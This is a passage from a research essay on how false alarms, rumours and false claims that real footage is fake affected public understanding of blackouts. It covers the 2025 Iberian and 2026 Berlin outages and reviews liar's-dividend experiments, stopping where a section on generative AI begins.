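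A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reported that neither a county's actual proportion of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The four surveys had 4,162 participants, about five times as many as Trainor and colleagues interviewed, but all lived in the southeastern United States. Much of the earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also found that false alarms made little difference.

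In laboratory experiments, researchers can decide who receives false alarms, so they don't have to compare different places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program, which gave some of them more false alarms than others. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, more false alarms moderately reduced the 354 participants' trust and their willingness to follow the advice. Because no real roads were at risk, participants may have taken the advice less seriously than a frightened household would.

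The wording of a warning also seems to matter. In a laboratory game described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, people took precautions more often when they were given a probability than when they were simply told what to do. The researchers thought the false certainty of the instructions made those warnings more prone to the cry-wolf effect. If no tornado appears, a forecaster who told people to take cover looks more clearly wrong than one who gave a 30% chance.

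Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response to a later warning but are unlikely to eliminate it. People can also respond late. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation alarm sounded falsely so many times that the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find that nobody else had come. In *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident told Nautilus magazine that if the alarm sounded again, she would wait to find out whether it was real. In a blackout, a minister or hospital manager who waited for confirmation would add to the recognition delay.

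### Official warnings and strangers' rumours

It is risky to apply the tornado-warning results to fabricated outage reports. A tornado warning comes from a weather service that people know by name, so each false alarm can damage that service's reputation, while a thousand anonymous accounts have no shared reputation to lose. Someone fooled by #DCblackout might sensibly trust unknown Twitter accounts less afterwards. This would help to hide a real blackout only if the distrust extended to honest witnesses, who are also strangers to a reader three hundred kilometres away. The tornado studies did not test whether distrust spreads in this way.

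False tornado warnings are also usually honest mistakes about a real storm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. An outage hoax is always a lie, so people may forgive it less easily than a forecaster's mistake. But many people who hear of a blackout have time to check the report, unlike a family that has to decide what to do about a tornado before it can see one.

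The comparison fits best when a hoaxer impersonates an authority, as in the British notice and the doctored typhoon notices. People who believed the British notice might trust National Grid less, although the company had done nothing wrong. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can limit scepticism about their warnings. So National Grid's denial three days before the supposed blackout may have protected its reputation as well as calming people.

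A utility deciding whether to send out a crew is more like police answering burglar alarms than families sheltering from tornadoes, because the police get false alarms from thousands of unrelated buildings. Officers in Salt Lake City did become complacent, but that probably took longer than a single evening of false outage reports.

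## What did rumours do during real blackouts?

An invented outage needs somebody to invent it, but rumours also appear during real blackouts when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour about a subject depends on how much it matters to people and how unclear the facts are:

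amount of rumour ∝ importance × ambiguity

They multiplied the two because they thought rumour stops if either is missing. Neither quantity has a unit, so the formula can't predict how many rumours a blackout will produce, but it suggests what they will be about. Residents of a dark city know that the power is off. They want to know why it failed and when it will return, but nobody around them can tell them.

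In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani treated rumour more as collective problem-solving than as a distortion of the truth. He argued that when ordinary news can't keep up with what people need to know, they pool their information and try out explanations together. Pooling should work better for the extent of a blackout than for its cause. A few hundred residents who have each seen one street could put together a decent map of where the lights are out, but they could only combine guesses about the cause, because none of them has seen the voltage on a transmission line.

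A study of the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile on 27 February 2010 suggests that a crowd can also be good at spotting false reports. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010), in *Twitter Under Crisis*, chose seven reports that proved true and seven that proved false, then sorted the tweets about each by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it. About 95% of the tweets about the true reports affirmed them, and only 0.3% denied them. Around half of the tweets about the false reports were denials, more than 150 times the share for the true reports.

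Counting denials would be an excellent way to filter outage reports if it worked in other conditions. But the researchers picked their 14 cases after they knew the truth, and most of the people tweeting had no reason to lie. Someone with several thousand accounts could post enough denials of a true report to make the filter reject it.

Later research was less encouraging about the first few hours. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga et al., 2016) followed 330 rumours through nine news events and found that users tended to support a rumour while it was still unverified, whether or not it later proved true. True rumours typically took about two hours to resolve, and false ones about fourteen. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people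 on Twitter. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so the result may not apply to a plain report that a street has lost power. Still, a crowd may begin to doubt a false report too late to help anyone who has to act in the first hour.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

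IODA flagged the fall in internet traffic in near real time, according to Hohlfeld, so the outside world could see the failure almost immediately. Witnesses could also still post. An employee in Lisbon recalls in Cloudflare's *Internet disruptions* that mobile networks worked for the first couple of hours and that he used his phone to send the company's first message about the outage. Cloudflare recorded more than twice the usual traffic on one Portuguese mobile network as customers looked for news.

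In its first statement, reported by the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, Spain's transmission grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said only that it was analysing the causes and putting all its resources into solving the problem. It also estimated that recovery would take six to ten hours. Newspapers abroad were already discussing the cause. Two hours after the failure, Britain's Daily Mail published an article asking whether renewable energy was to blame.

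In his first statement that afternoon, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez confirmed that the power had failed across the whole peninsula, according to La Moncloa's transcript, *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la reunión extraordinaria* (2025). He said the government had no conclusive information about the cause and was not ruling anything out. He also asked people to follow official sources, keep their calls short and avoid spreading hoaxes.

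By then engineers were already restoring power. At about 5 p.m., Red Eléctrica (2025) announced on social media that electricity had returned to parts of ten Spanish regions. At 7:37 p.m., the trade publication Enlit reported that the company had restored a fifth of demand. Later that evening Sánchez put the figure at almost half, according to La Moncloa, and added that Red Eléctrica could not say for certain when supply would return to normal. By 7 a.m. the next day the company had restored 99.95% of demand. That morning the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that the cause was still not entirely clear.

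Engineers therefore restored nearly everyone's power before anyone could fully explain why it had failed. They needed to know which lines and power stations they could safely reconnect, but not the whole chain of events behind the collapse. This limits how much a false story about the cause could have hindered the repairs.

### Battery radios

As the afternoon went on and phone masts ran out of backup power, many residents could follow this news only by radio. At one point, 20% of all Spanish adults were listening at home, according to figures discussed in Cridland's *Emergency radio listening*, though Cridland found it slightly unclear how the researchers had collected them. Far fewer listened at work, possibly because few workplaces have a battery-powered radio.

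Radio seems to have been the last medium that many people had during Spain's blackout. Zumeta (2025), in *The lessons of Spain's blackout for radio's future*, published on the website of a radio industry body, wrote that the blackout had brought down every other medium in the country. That is an exaggeration, given how many people used their phones in the first hours. CIS, Spain's public polling institute, found that 41.6% of people had missed having something at home during the blackout. Of these, 15.5% had missed a battery radio, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed.

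A radio broadcast is also much harder to flood with false reports than a social media feed, because someone with ten thousand accounts cannot get a claim into the news bulletin unless the station's journalists believe it. Journalists can still broadcast a wrong guess, however, and their listeners cannot easily look for other reports when the internet is down.

### Hackers, the weather and solar panels

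Most of what is known about the rumours comes from the *Rapid Response Report* (2025) by Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups. CAAD's analysts searched for posts published between 27 April and 7 May and found about 787,000 in Spanish, 528,000 in English and 86,000 in Portuguese. In the first hours, many of the most popular posts were accurate reports, cautious speculation or jokes.

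Their method shows how little residents discussed whether there was a blackout. The analysts searched for posts that mentioned Spain, Portugal or Iberia, but warned that this would miss many local posts, because people rarely name their own country when everybody there knows the power is off. When they dropped the place names and searched by the posters' location, the number of Portuguese-language posts rose from 86,000 to 333,000, although some of the extra posts may have been about electricity in general. A foreign observer who searched for "blackout Portugal" would have missed many of the best witnesses and read many posts from people in Brazil.

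The first big rumour, in all three languages, was that hackers, usually Russian ones, had caused the blackout. A Portuguese minister made it more credible within hours when he told a journalist who asked about a cyberattack that it was possible. Messages also claimed that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called the blackout a Russian attack. She had not, according to *Fact-Check Dispatch* from the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters.

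On 29 April Red Eléctrica ruled out a cyberattack, and CAAD found that most of the speculation about hackers then faded. But suspecting hackers that day was still reasonable, though wrong, because the authorities did not all agree. A Spanish court opened a case the same day to determine whether an attack had caused the blackout, and Sánchez said every hypothesis remained open, as the Portuguese newspaper Barlavento reported. EBU noted that the government was still not ruling out an attack when the environment minister later described a newly discovered loss of generation 19 seconds before the blackout.

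People also blamed the weather. Cloudflare's account quotes Portugal's grid operator as saying that extreme temperature variations in Spain had caused "induced atmospheric vibration" in high-voltage lines. Readers had particular reason to believe this explanation because it was attributed to the company that runs the grid, but the operator later denied it.

Renewable energy became the main target 12 to 24 hours after the failure, especially in English. About 140,000 of the English posts, more than a quarter, contained terms such as "renewables", "net zero", "cyberattack" or "cover up", and their number peaked on 29 April, after the power had returned. CAAD warns that some of these posts were accurate. It also campaigns against climate disinformation, which gives it a reason to count criticism of renewables as disinformation. At the time, nobody had enough evidence to show that the criticism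 was wrong.

Other fakes exaggerated how far the blackout reached. EBU describes a picture of Spain in darkness, apparently taken from the International Space Station. Somebody had used a filter to darken Spain in a 2014 NASA photograph, which left a suspiciously sharp edge along the Portuguese border. An Argentine news outlet published the picture. Another picture, probably AI-generated, showed all of France without lights. A third showed the Balearic Islands dark, although they had never lost power. Fact-checkers at Spain's public broadcaster noted that night fell at 9:32 p.m., by which time A Coruña had recovered about 35% of its supply, so a genuine image would have shown lights there.

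These were good conditions for the liar's dividend. Fake pictures, at least one probably made by AI, were circulating about a real blackout, and fact-checkers were publicly exposing them. Someone could have argued that the blackout was fake too. But none of the main stories CAAD identified claimed the power had stayed on. Even the people who alleged a cover-up thought the government was hiding the reason for the blackout, or had switched off the power deliberately.

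### What the investigators found

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published their factual report on 3 October 2025 and their final report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel attributed the blackout to "many interacting factors" rather than a single cause (ENTSO-E, 2026).

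The immediate problem was high voltage. Besides the energy that customers use, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, and power stations help to keep the voltage down by absorbing some. The slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show that plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and then 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants shut themselves off. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of the European grid.

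Wind and solar plants contributed to this. Many absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that a significant number disconnected before the voltage reached the limits specified for their connection points. But several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica had asked them to. Operators had to connect Red Eléctrica's own voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and had connected only about 58% of its capacity by 12:32.

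The rumour that Spain simply had too much solar power was wrong, but the way owners ran their wind and solar plants did play a part. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). This explanation is hard to fit into a social media post, and almost a year passed before the panel could give it.

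In the meantime, CIS found that 46.2% of people in Spain put the blackout down to an accident or a fault in the electricity system, and 26.6% believed that somebody had caused it deliberately, for example with a cyberattack. A few months after the blackout, 36% of people in Spain and 22% in Britain named excessive dependence on renewables as one of its causes, according to a CAAD study cited in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How not to talk about a blackout*. Neither poll shows that rumours changed anyone's mind, since many of these people may already have disliked renewables or feared Russia.

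The final report did not end the argument either, partly because the panel was not asked to assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2026) said on the first anniversary that it "did not fail". In June, the president of Aelec, an association of large electricity companies, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation. This is power from large spinning machines that help to steady the voltage. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that she also accused Red Eléctrica of ignoring earlier warnings. González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026) reports that in October the regulator criticised how Red Eléctrica had coordinated the recovery. With money and reputations at stake, electricity companies could probably have kept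 this dispute going for 18 months even if there had been no rumours.

### Berlin, January 2026

At about 6 a.m. on Saturday 3 January 2026, somebody set fire to a bridge that carried power cables over a canal in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households, or around 100,000 people, and 74 care homes lost electricity in freezing weather, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Engineers did not restore power to everyone until the afternoon of 7 January, which made it the city's longest power cut since 1945.

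The burnt cables showed why the power had failed, but not who had burnt them. A letter on Indymedia, a left-wing website, claimed the attack for the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a far-left group that has attacked infrastructure around Berlin since 2011. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported that the letter's writers said they were targeting "the fossil fuel economy". Berlin's criminal police judged the letter authentic, according to Wikipedia's *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*.

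On 5 January, the conservative MP Roderich Kiesewetter said the letter's odd grammar looked like a translation and suggested that Russia might be involved. He shared an analysis which concluded that the letter was probably a machine translation from Russian, according to Brussels Signal's *German group that claimed to be behind Berlin blackout denies Russian involvement* (2026). The next day, Berlin's deputy police chief called such reports "fake news", and DW reported that the authorities were ruling out foreign involvement.

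More letters followed. One, on the left-wing site Knack News, also used the Vulkangruppe's name and dismissed the suspicion of Russia as an attempt by officials to hide their powerlessness. Brussels Signal noted that nobody could verify it. On 7 January, a group that claimed responsibility for arson attacks in 2011 distanced itself from the new attack. Another letter, which has since disappeared from the internet, threatened a further attack, so on 8 January police inspected electrical sites in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, on the other side of the city. They found nothing new.

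The Berlin letters were hard to assess because anyone could sign one with the group's name. This is the reverse of Douceur's Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many. OSW describes the Vulkangruppe as scattered cells that operate independently, so even a genuine member might not know whether another cell had lit the fire. A letter with a detail that only the arsonists knew would have been much stronger evidence than another statement of the group's politics.

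Suspicion of Russia does not seem to have delayed the repairs. The grid operator first expected to restore everyone's power by 8 January and finished a day early. The threatening letter did take up some police time, since they could hardly have ignored it five days after a real attack. It concerned a single district and led to one round of inspections. If there had been forty letters, each about a different district, the police would have had a long queue of sites to check and no good way to choose between them.

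Three weeks after the fire, the federal police offered a €1 million reward for information identifying suspects. By then the public had several accounts from the letters of who was responsible, and investigators had arrested no one.

### Did anyone doubt the blackouts themselves?

In both blackouts, people agreed quickly that the power was off and went on arguing about why.

| | **Spain and Portugal** | **Berlin** |
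|---|---|---|
| **Occurrence** | Known abroad within two hours | Known the same day |
| **Extent** | Clear the same day, despite faked pictures | About 45,000 households, on the grid operator's figures |
| **Cause** | Official explanation after 326 days; blame still in dispute in October 2026 | Arson clear at once; arsonists unidentified after three weeks |
| **Duration** | Estimated at 6 to 10 hours; up to 16 in places | Estimated to end on 8 January; ended on 7 January |

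This fits Allport and Postman's formula, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. Both blackouts also happened in democracies with independent media, where residents could soon leave the affected area or telephone someone outside it. No large group of accounts is known to have tried to deny either blackout, so we can't tell from these cases what effect such an attempt would have had.

People are more easily wrong about how far a blackout has spread than about whether it happened. During the Iberian blackout, a Brazilian journalist claimed that Turkey, Ukraine, Lebanon, Venezuela, Argentina and South Africa had also lost power in one coordinated attack. A photograph said to show people stuck on an escalator in Belgium drew more than 200,000 views, though it had appeared online in 2021. Cloudflare's measurements that day showed no national disruption in Belgium, which was good reason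 to doubt that the blackout had spread there, but most people who saw the photograph probably didn't check them.

Officials can also misjudge the extent of a blackout without any false reports. Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, said he had spent the first day of the city's blackout coordinating the response by phone, but journalists found that he had also played tennis. His party's chairman explained that Wegner had been slow to learn how far the outage reached. The chairman had an obvious reason to excuse a colleague, but if the explanation was true, the mayor underestimated a blackout affecting 100,000 of the city's residents for part of a day. Outsiders also underestimated the 2015 Ukrainian blackout at first.

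When most of Venezuela lost power for several days in March 2019, President Nicolás Maduro's government acknowledged the blackout, although it controlled much of the news media. Censorship might make it possible to deny a blackout for longer, but the government could not expect millions of people without power to believe a denial. It could still hope that they would blame someone else, and it claimed that American sabotage had caused the blackout. Many engineers blamed badly maintained power lines instead. The security services arrested the journalist Luis Carlos Díaz and accused him of involvement.

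A censor would have a better chance of hiding a blackout in a small, remote place whose phone lines had also failed. The residents would know about it but could not tell anyone outside, and few people elsewhere would notice their silence. The public record would not include this case or any other successful concealment.

The clearest known exception to the pattern is the data-centre failure that Hohlfeld and his colleagues found in internet routing records. Backup diesel generators there began to fail several hours after the Iberian grid collapsed, but nobody reported it publicly until the researchers did in 2026. The data centre's staff and some of its customers must have known, but no censor or flood of false reports had kept it from everyone else. Anyone who noticed the drop in traffic that afternoon already had an explanation, because the whole country was without power.

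## Do people reject real evidence when told it is fake?

There was no organised denial of the Iberian or Berlin blackout to study, so the best evidence of how well one would work comes from experiments on political scandals. Participants learn of a true story about a politician and then read the politician's false claim that it is fake.

### Denying a written story

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such claims with five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Everyone read or watched a real story about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation.

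The statement came in two versions. One appealed to general uncertainty about what is true. The researchers modelled it on remarks like that of Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". The other version accused the politician's opponents of spreading the story, which gave his supporters a reason to rally round him.

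Both versions raised support for the politician when the story was written. Averaged across the experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations for general uncertainty and 0.21 for blaming opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read one of the statements. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile toward the politician.

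A politician in trouble wants support, but someone hiding a blackout needs people to doubt that it happened. Schiff and colleagues also measured belief in the story, and the statements did not change it significantly in three of the experiments. In the fifth experiment, they asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, and they found a difference.

| | No response | General uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
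|---|---|---|---|
| **Believed the story** | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| **Unsure** | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| **Disbelieved it** | 25% | 29% | 28% |

If a denial had the same effect on written reports of a blackout, eight or nine in every hundred outsiders would stop believing the reports, and most of those would become unsure rather than decide the reports were false. That would not keep a blackout secret, but it could delay help if one of them was a neighbouring governor with spare generators, because an official who is unsure may wait for confirmation.

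Deepfakes and fake news may not explain much of this effect. In the third experiment, participants read the statement about general uncertainty, a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, or an apology. The statement earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, and the plain denial earned 0.05 more, but the difference between the statement and the plain denial could easily be due to chance. People may give some weight to anyone who says a story isn't true, as they presumably did long before AI. Plain denials may work better today because people have heard of fakes, but the experiment could not test that.

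A correction may undo the effect of the politician's claim. In the second experiment, his gain in support fell from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. This is a fairly weak test because the original gain was so small.

### Denying a video

In the first and fourth experiments, about half the participants watched the scandal on video, and the rest read a transcript. When the politician called the video a deepfake and appealed to general uncertainty, his support did not rise in either experiment. Blaming opponents did not help him in February 2021 either, but in November 2022 it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

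Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to deny because people treat it more like something they have seen for themselves. They also acknowledged another explanation. A politician who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making it, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story is wrong and may be less believable, whatever people think of video.

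It is unclear why blaming opponents worked in November 2022. The experiment followed an election, when people may have been more willing to believe the worst of the other party. The researchers had also recruited participants through a different company. Awareness of deepfakes had grown too, as 22% of participants in the first experiment had never heard of them, compared with 8% in the fourth. If growing awareness was the reason, false denials of video should work better now than they did then. But this was one positive result in four attempts, so it could be a fluke.

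Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, considered it premature to conclude that denials don't work against video, because participants had found half of the earlier videos somewhat familiar and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 they ran an online experiment using genuine clips that few Germans would know. Each showed a state politician, one a Texas Republican and the other a Connecticut Democrat, speaking with a slur and long pauses. The 182 participants, 63% of them students, imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented response in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

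| | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership ability (1 to 7), Texas politician** | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| **Leadership ability (1 to 7), Connecticut politician** | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| **Video judged manipulated (1 to 7), Texas politician** | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| **Video judged manipulated (1 to 7), Connecticut politician** | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Compared with an apology, the false claim raised leadership ratings from about 3.0 to 4.2 and made people more inclined to think a genuine video was fake. But an apology is a poor baseline because it is also a confession. Politicians who admit to being drunk at work will probably look like worse leaders than those who say nothing, so some of the gap may come from the apology doing harm instead of the lie helping. A third group that saw no response would have separated the two effects, as Grohmann and colleagues recognise. For a blackout,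 the equivalent study would compare people's trust in footage of dark streets after the grid company denies the blackout with their trust after the company confirms it. Trust would almost certainly be lower after the denial, but that wouldn't show how a denial affects trust in footage that nobody has confirmed.

They also estimated that only 0.2 points of the 1.2-point gap in leadership ratings, or about a sixth, came from people judging the video to be manipulated, which suggests that the apology mattered a lot. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single question about the video and on assumptions about which judgement influenced the other.

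People who had just read the Texas politician's apology, which only makes sense if the video is real, still gave an average rating of around 4, or "undecided", when asked whether someone had manipulated the video. Slurred speech may look like a trick of editing, or asking people about deepfakes may be enough to make them suspicious of almost anything.

### Warnings that spread too far

Several experiments have tested whether people who hear about fakes start to doubt real material even when nobody has denied it. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two of them, both run in 2020. In one, 1,396 Americans watched a video of an invented politician promising to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor and half saw a deepfake of it. Some participants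 in each group first read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning was true and made no claim about the clip.

The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of whatever they were watching, and it did not help them spot the fake. On a seven-point scale, it increased suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

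For the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues chose a real but surprising video of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Of the people who saw it without a warning, 24% thought it was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who had read the warning. The warning also lowered, by 14 percentage points, the share of people who answered "true" when asked afterwards whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

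The researchers placed the warning directly above the video, whereas a news item about deepfakes would usually be much farther from the footage it casts doubt on. During a blackout, though, warnings and footage could easily appear side by side, because fact-checkers would be exposing fake pictures in the same feed where residents were posting real ones. The researchers did not measure how long the suspicion lasted.

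Hoes et al. found a similar problem with three common responses to misinformation: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of it. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, all three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

Unlike the deepfake warning, these measures did some good, so they could still be worthwhile when there are many false reports. As an invented example, suppose a reader believes 80% of true outage reports and 40% of false ones. Given 10 true reports and 190 false ones, she would believe 8 true and 76 false, so about 10% of the reports she believed would be true. If a fact-check cut her belief in true reports to 70% and in false ones to 20%, she would believe 7 true and 38 false, so about 16% would be true. She would make fewer mistakes overall but miss one more real outage.

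Newer research suggests that fakes can have this effect even when they are labelled. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants clearly labelled AI videos and the rest videos made by people. Everyone then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later videos more and felt less confident in their own judgement. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants, but people now see AI videos every day, so the experiment is closer to ordinary life than a warning above a clip is.

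Not every warning has this effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which media literacy warnings had almost no measurable impact. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake footage of politicians but did not restore the politicians' reputations, though the harm had mostly faded by the end of the week anyway. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments in which a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime still influenced viewers who had read that it was fake.

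So people can accept that a video is fake and still react to it, which might limit the effect of a false denial during a blackout. A woman who reads that footage of her sister's blacked-out town is AI-generated may half believe it and still call her sister.

### Real recordings that people called fake

Outside the laboratory, denials have had mixed success. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied several denials from Sudan's civil war. In the summer of 2023, somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol claimed that AI had produced the recording, but later investigations showed that it was real.

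Mohamed sorted 105 of the most-liked comments on X about Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted his claim, while 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters thought the recording was too complicated to be fake. One pointed to a GPS device in the background and to a moment when two people talked over each other. Others said they had never trusted Ardol.

A different denial was far more successful. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any new video of him was AI-generated or showed a double or a robot. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him after his supposed death, 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure, according to Mohamed.

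These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because popular comments on X come from a small and vocal group, while the second figure comes from a survey. But the claim about Hemedti might have been more persuasive for good reasons. Ardol was obviously trying to protect himself, whereas the people who said Hemedti was dead were not in the video, and well-known politicians repeated the story. Many Sudanese also wanted it to be true. A third of the people Beam Reports surveyed said they had felt happy at the news.

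Mohamed also examined reactions to an AI-generated recording of the army's commander. Again, most commenters distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. More often, they defended the army or attacked the man who had shared the recording. Some thought the recording was real and argued that the commander was right. People who reject a fake for such reasons could just as easily reject a genuine recording.

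In 2026, during the Iran war, people similarly dismissed authentic videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as AI-made. We cannot tell from their posts how many viewers believed the videos were fake. As with Hemedti, the evidence was video of one man, and almost no viewers could check on him in person.

Sometimes a claim that real evidence is fake only has to convince a few people who can act. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. A claim that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. Officials can also mistake real evidence for a fake when no one has lied to them. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of using a deepfake to get high-school cheerleaders into trouble for vaping. Ternovski and colleagues recount that the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and that forensic experts found no evidence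 that anyone had manipulated the footage.

A liar can also point to actual fakes to discredit real evidence. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012". Pointing to some fake pictures makes all the pictures easier to dismiss, even though it doesn't show that the others are fake.

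### From one politician to a province without power

None of these experiments asked about an outage. A blackout should be harder to deny than a scandal because far more people witness it. Participants also usually saw only the story and the denial, whereas someone who doubts a blackout can look for more evidence as it comes in.

Having many witnesses protects against some denials better than others. Suppose a reader far from the province sees ten videos of dark streets and thinks that each has a 30% chance of being fake. If the fakes would have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all ten are fake is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that a single group made every one of them. Then:

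chance that all ten are fake = 10% + 90% × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Another hundred videos would leave this figure at 10%, because a claim that a hostile country is flooding the internet with fake blackout videos applies to all of them at once. A denial that attacks only one video does little harm when nine others remain. The flooding claim also blames an opponent, and in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only claims of that kind ever worked against video. To get below 10%, the reader needs an independent check, such as a call to a friend who lives in the affected area.

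Blackout footage may also be unusually easy to doubt, because people film it in the dark, often with shaking hands, and send it over a failing network. A fake photograph of a lit kitchen, used to suggest that the power is on, would not have these flaws. In one experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), visual distortion sharply reduced the credibility of a real video even though its content stayed the same. The experiment used a single video and American participants, so the result may not hold for footage of an emergency, where viewers might expect poor quality and even find it convincing. Dashti (2026) warns in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that AI detectors can also wrongly flag genuine material that was compressed or recorded in difficult conditions.

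As the mobile network gets worse, short written posts will probably get through more easily than videos. Outsiders may then have to rely more on text, and denials worked best against that kind of evidence.

Dashti, who writes about evidence at the International Criminal Court, also notes that it takes one sentence to say a video might be AI-made, while proving it is real can require the original file, records from the website that hosted it and an expert. The objection can delay proceedings even if it never convinces the judges. A news editor or a duty officer in another region could face the same problem during a blackout, with hours to decide instead of months. But they don't need to authenticate any particular video. They only need to know whether the power is off, and one call to a hospital in the province might settle that.

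Who makes the denial could also matter. In the experiments, the politicians had an obvious reason to lie, and their claims still had some effect. The invented spokesman in the grid company's jacket might be more convincing, since viewers would expect the company to know whether its network is running, or less convincing if they assume that a company will always play down its own failures, as many did with Amazon. The scandal experiments don't show which is more likely, because the accused politician always made the denial.

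False denials are most likely to work on people who know nobody in the province, see mainly written posts and would rather believe that nothing has happened. In wartime, many of the government's supporters elsewhere in the country could fit this description, especially if officials say the enemy invented the blackout. A minister in a distant capital with no direct line to the control room could fit it too.

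## What does generative AI add?

Many of the deceptions described so far did not need generative AI. The Louisiana hoaxers used copied websites and a staged video in 2014, the attackers in Ukraine used automated calls in 2015, and Chinese government employees apparently wrote hundreds of millions of posts a year themselves. To judge what AI adds, we have to compare what the same liar could do then and can do now. The difference is very large for some tasks and close to nothing for others.

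### Cost and volume

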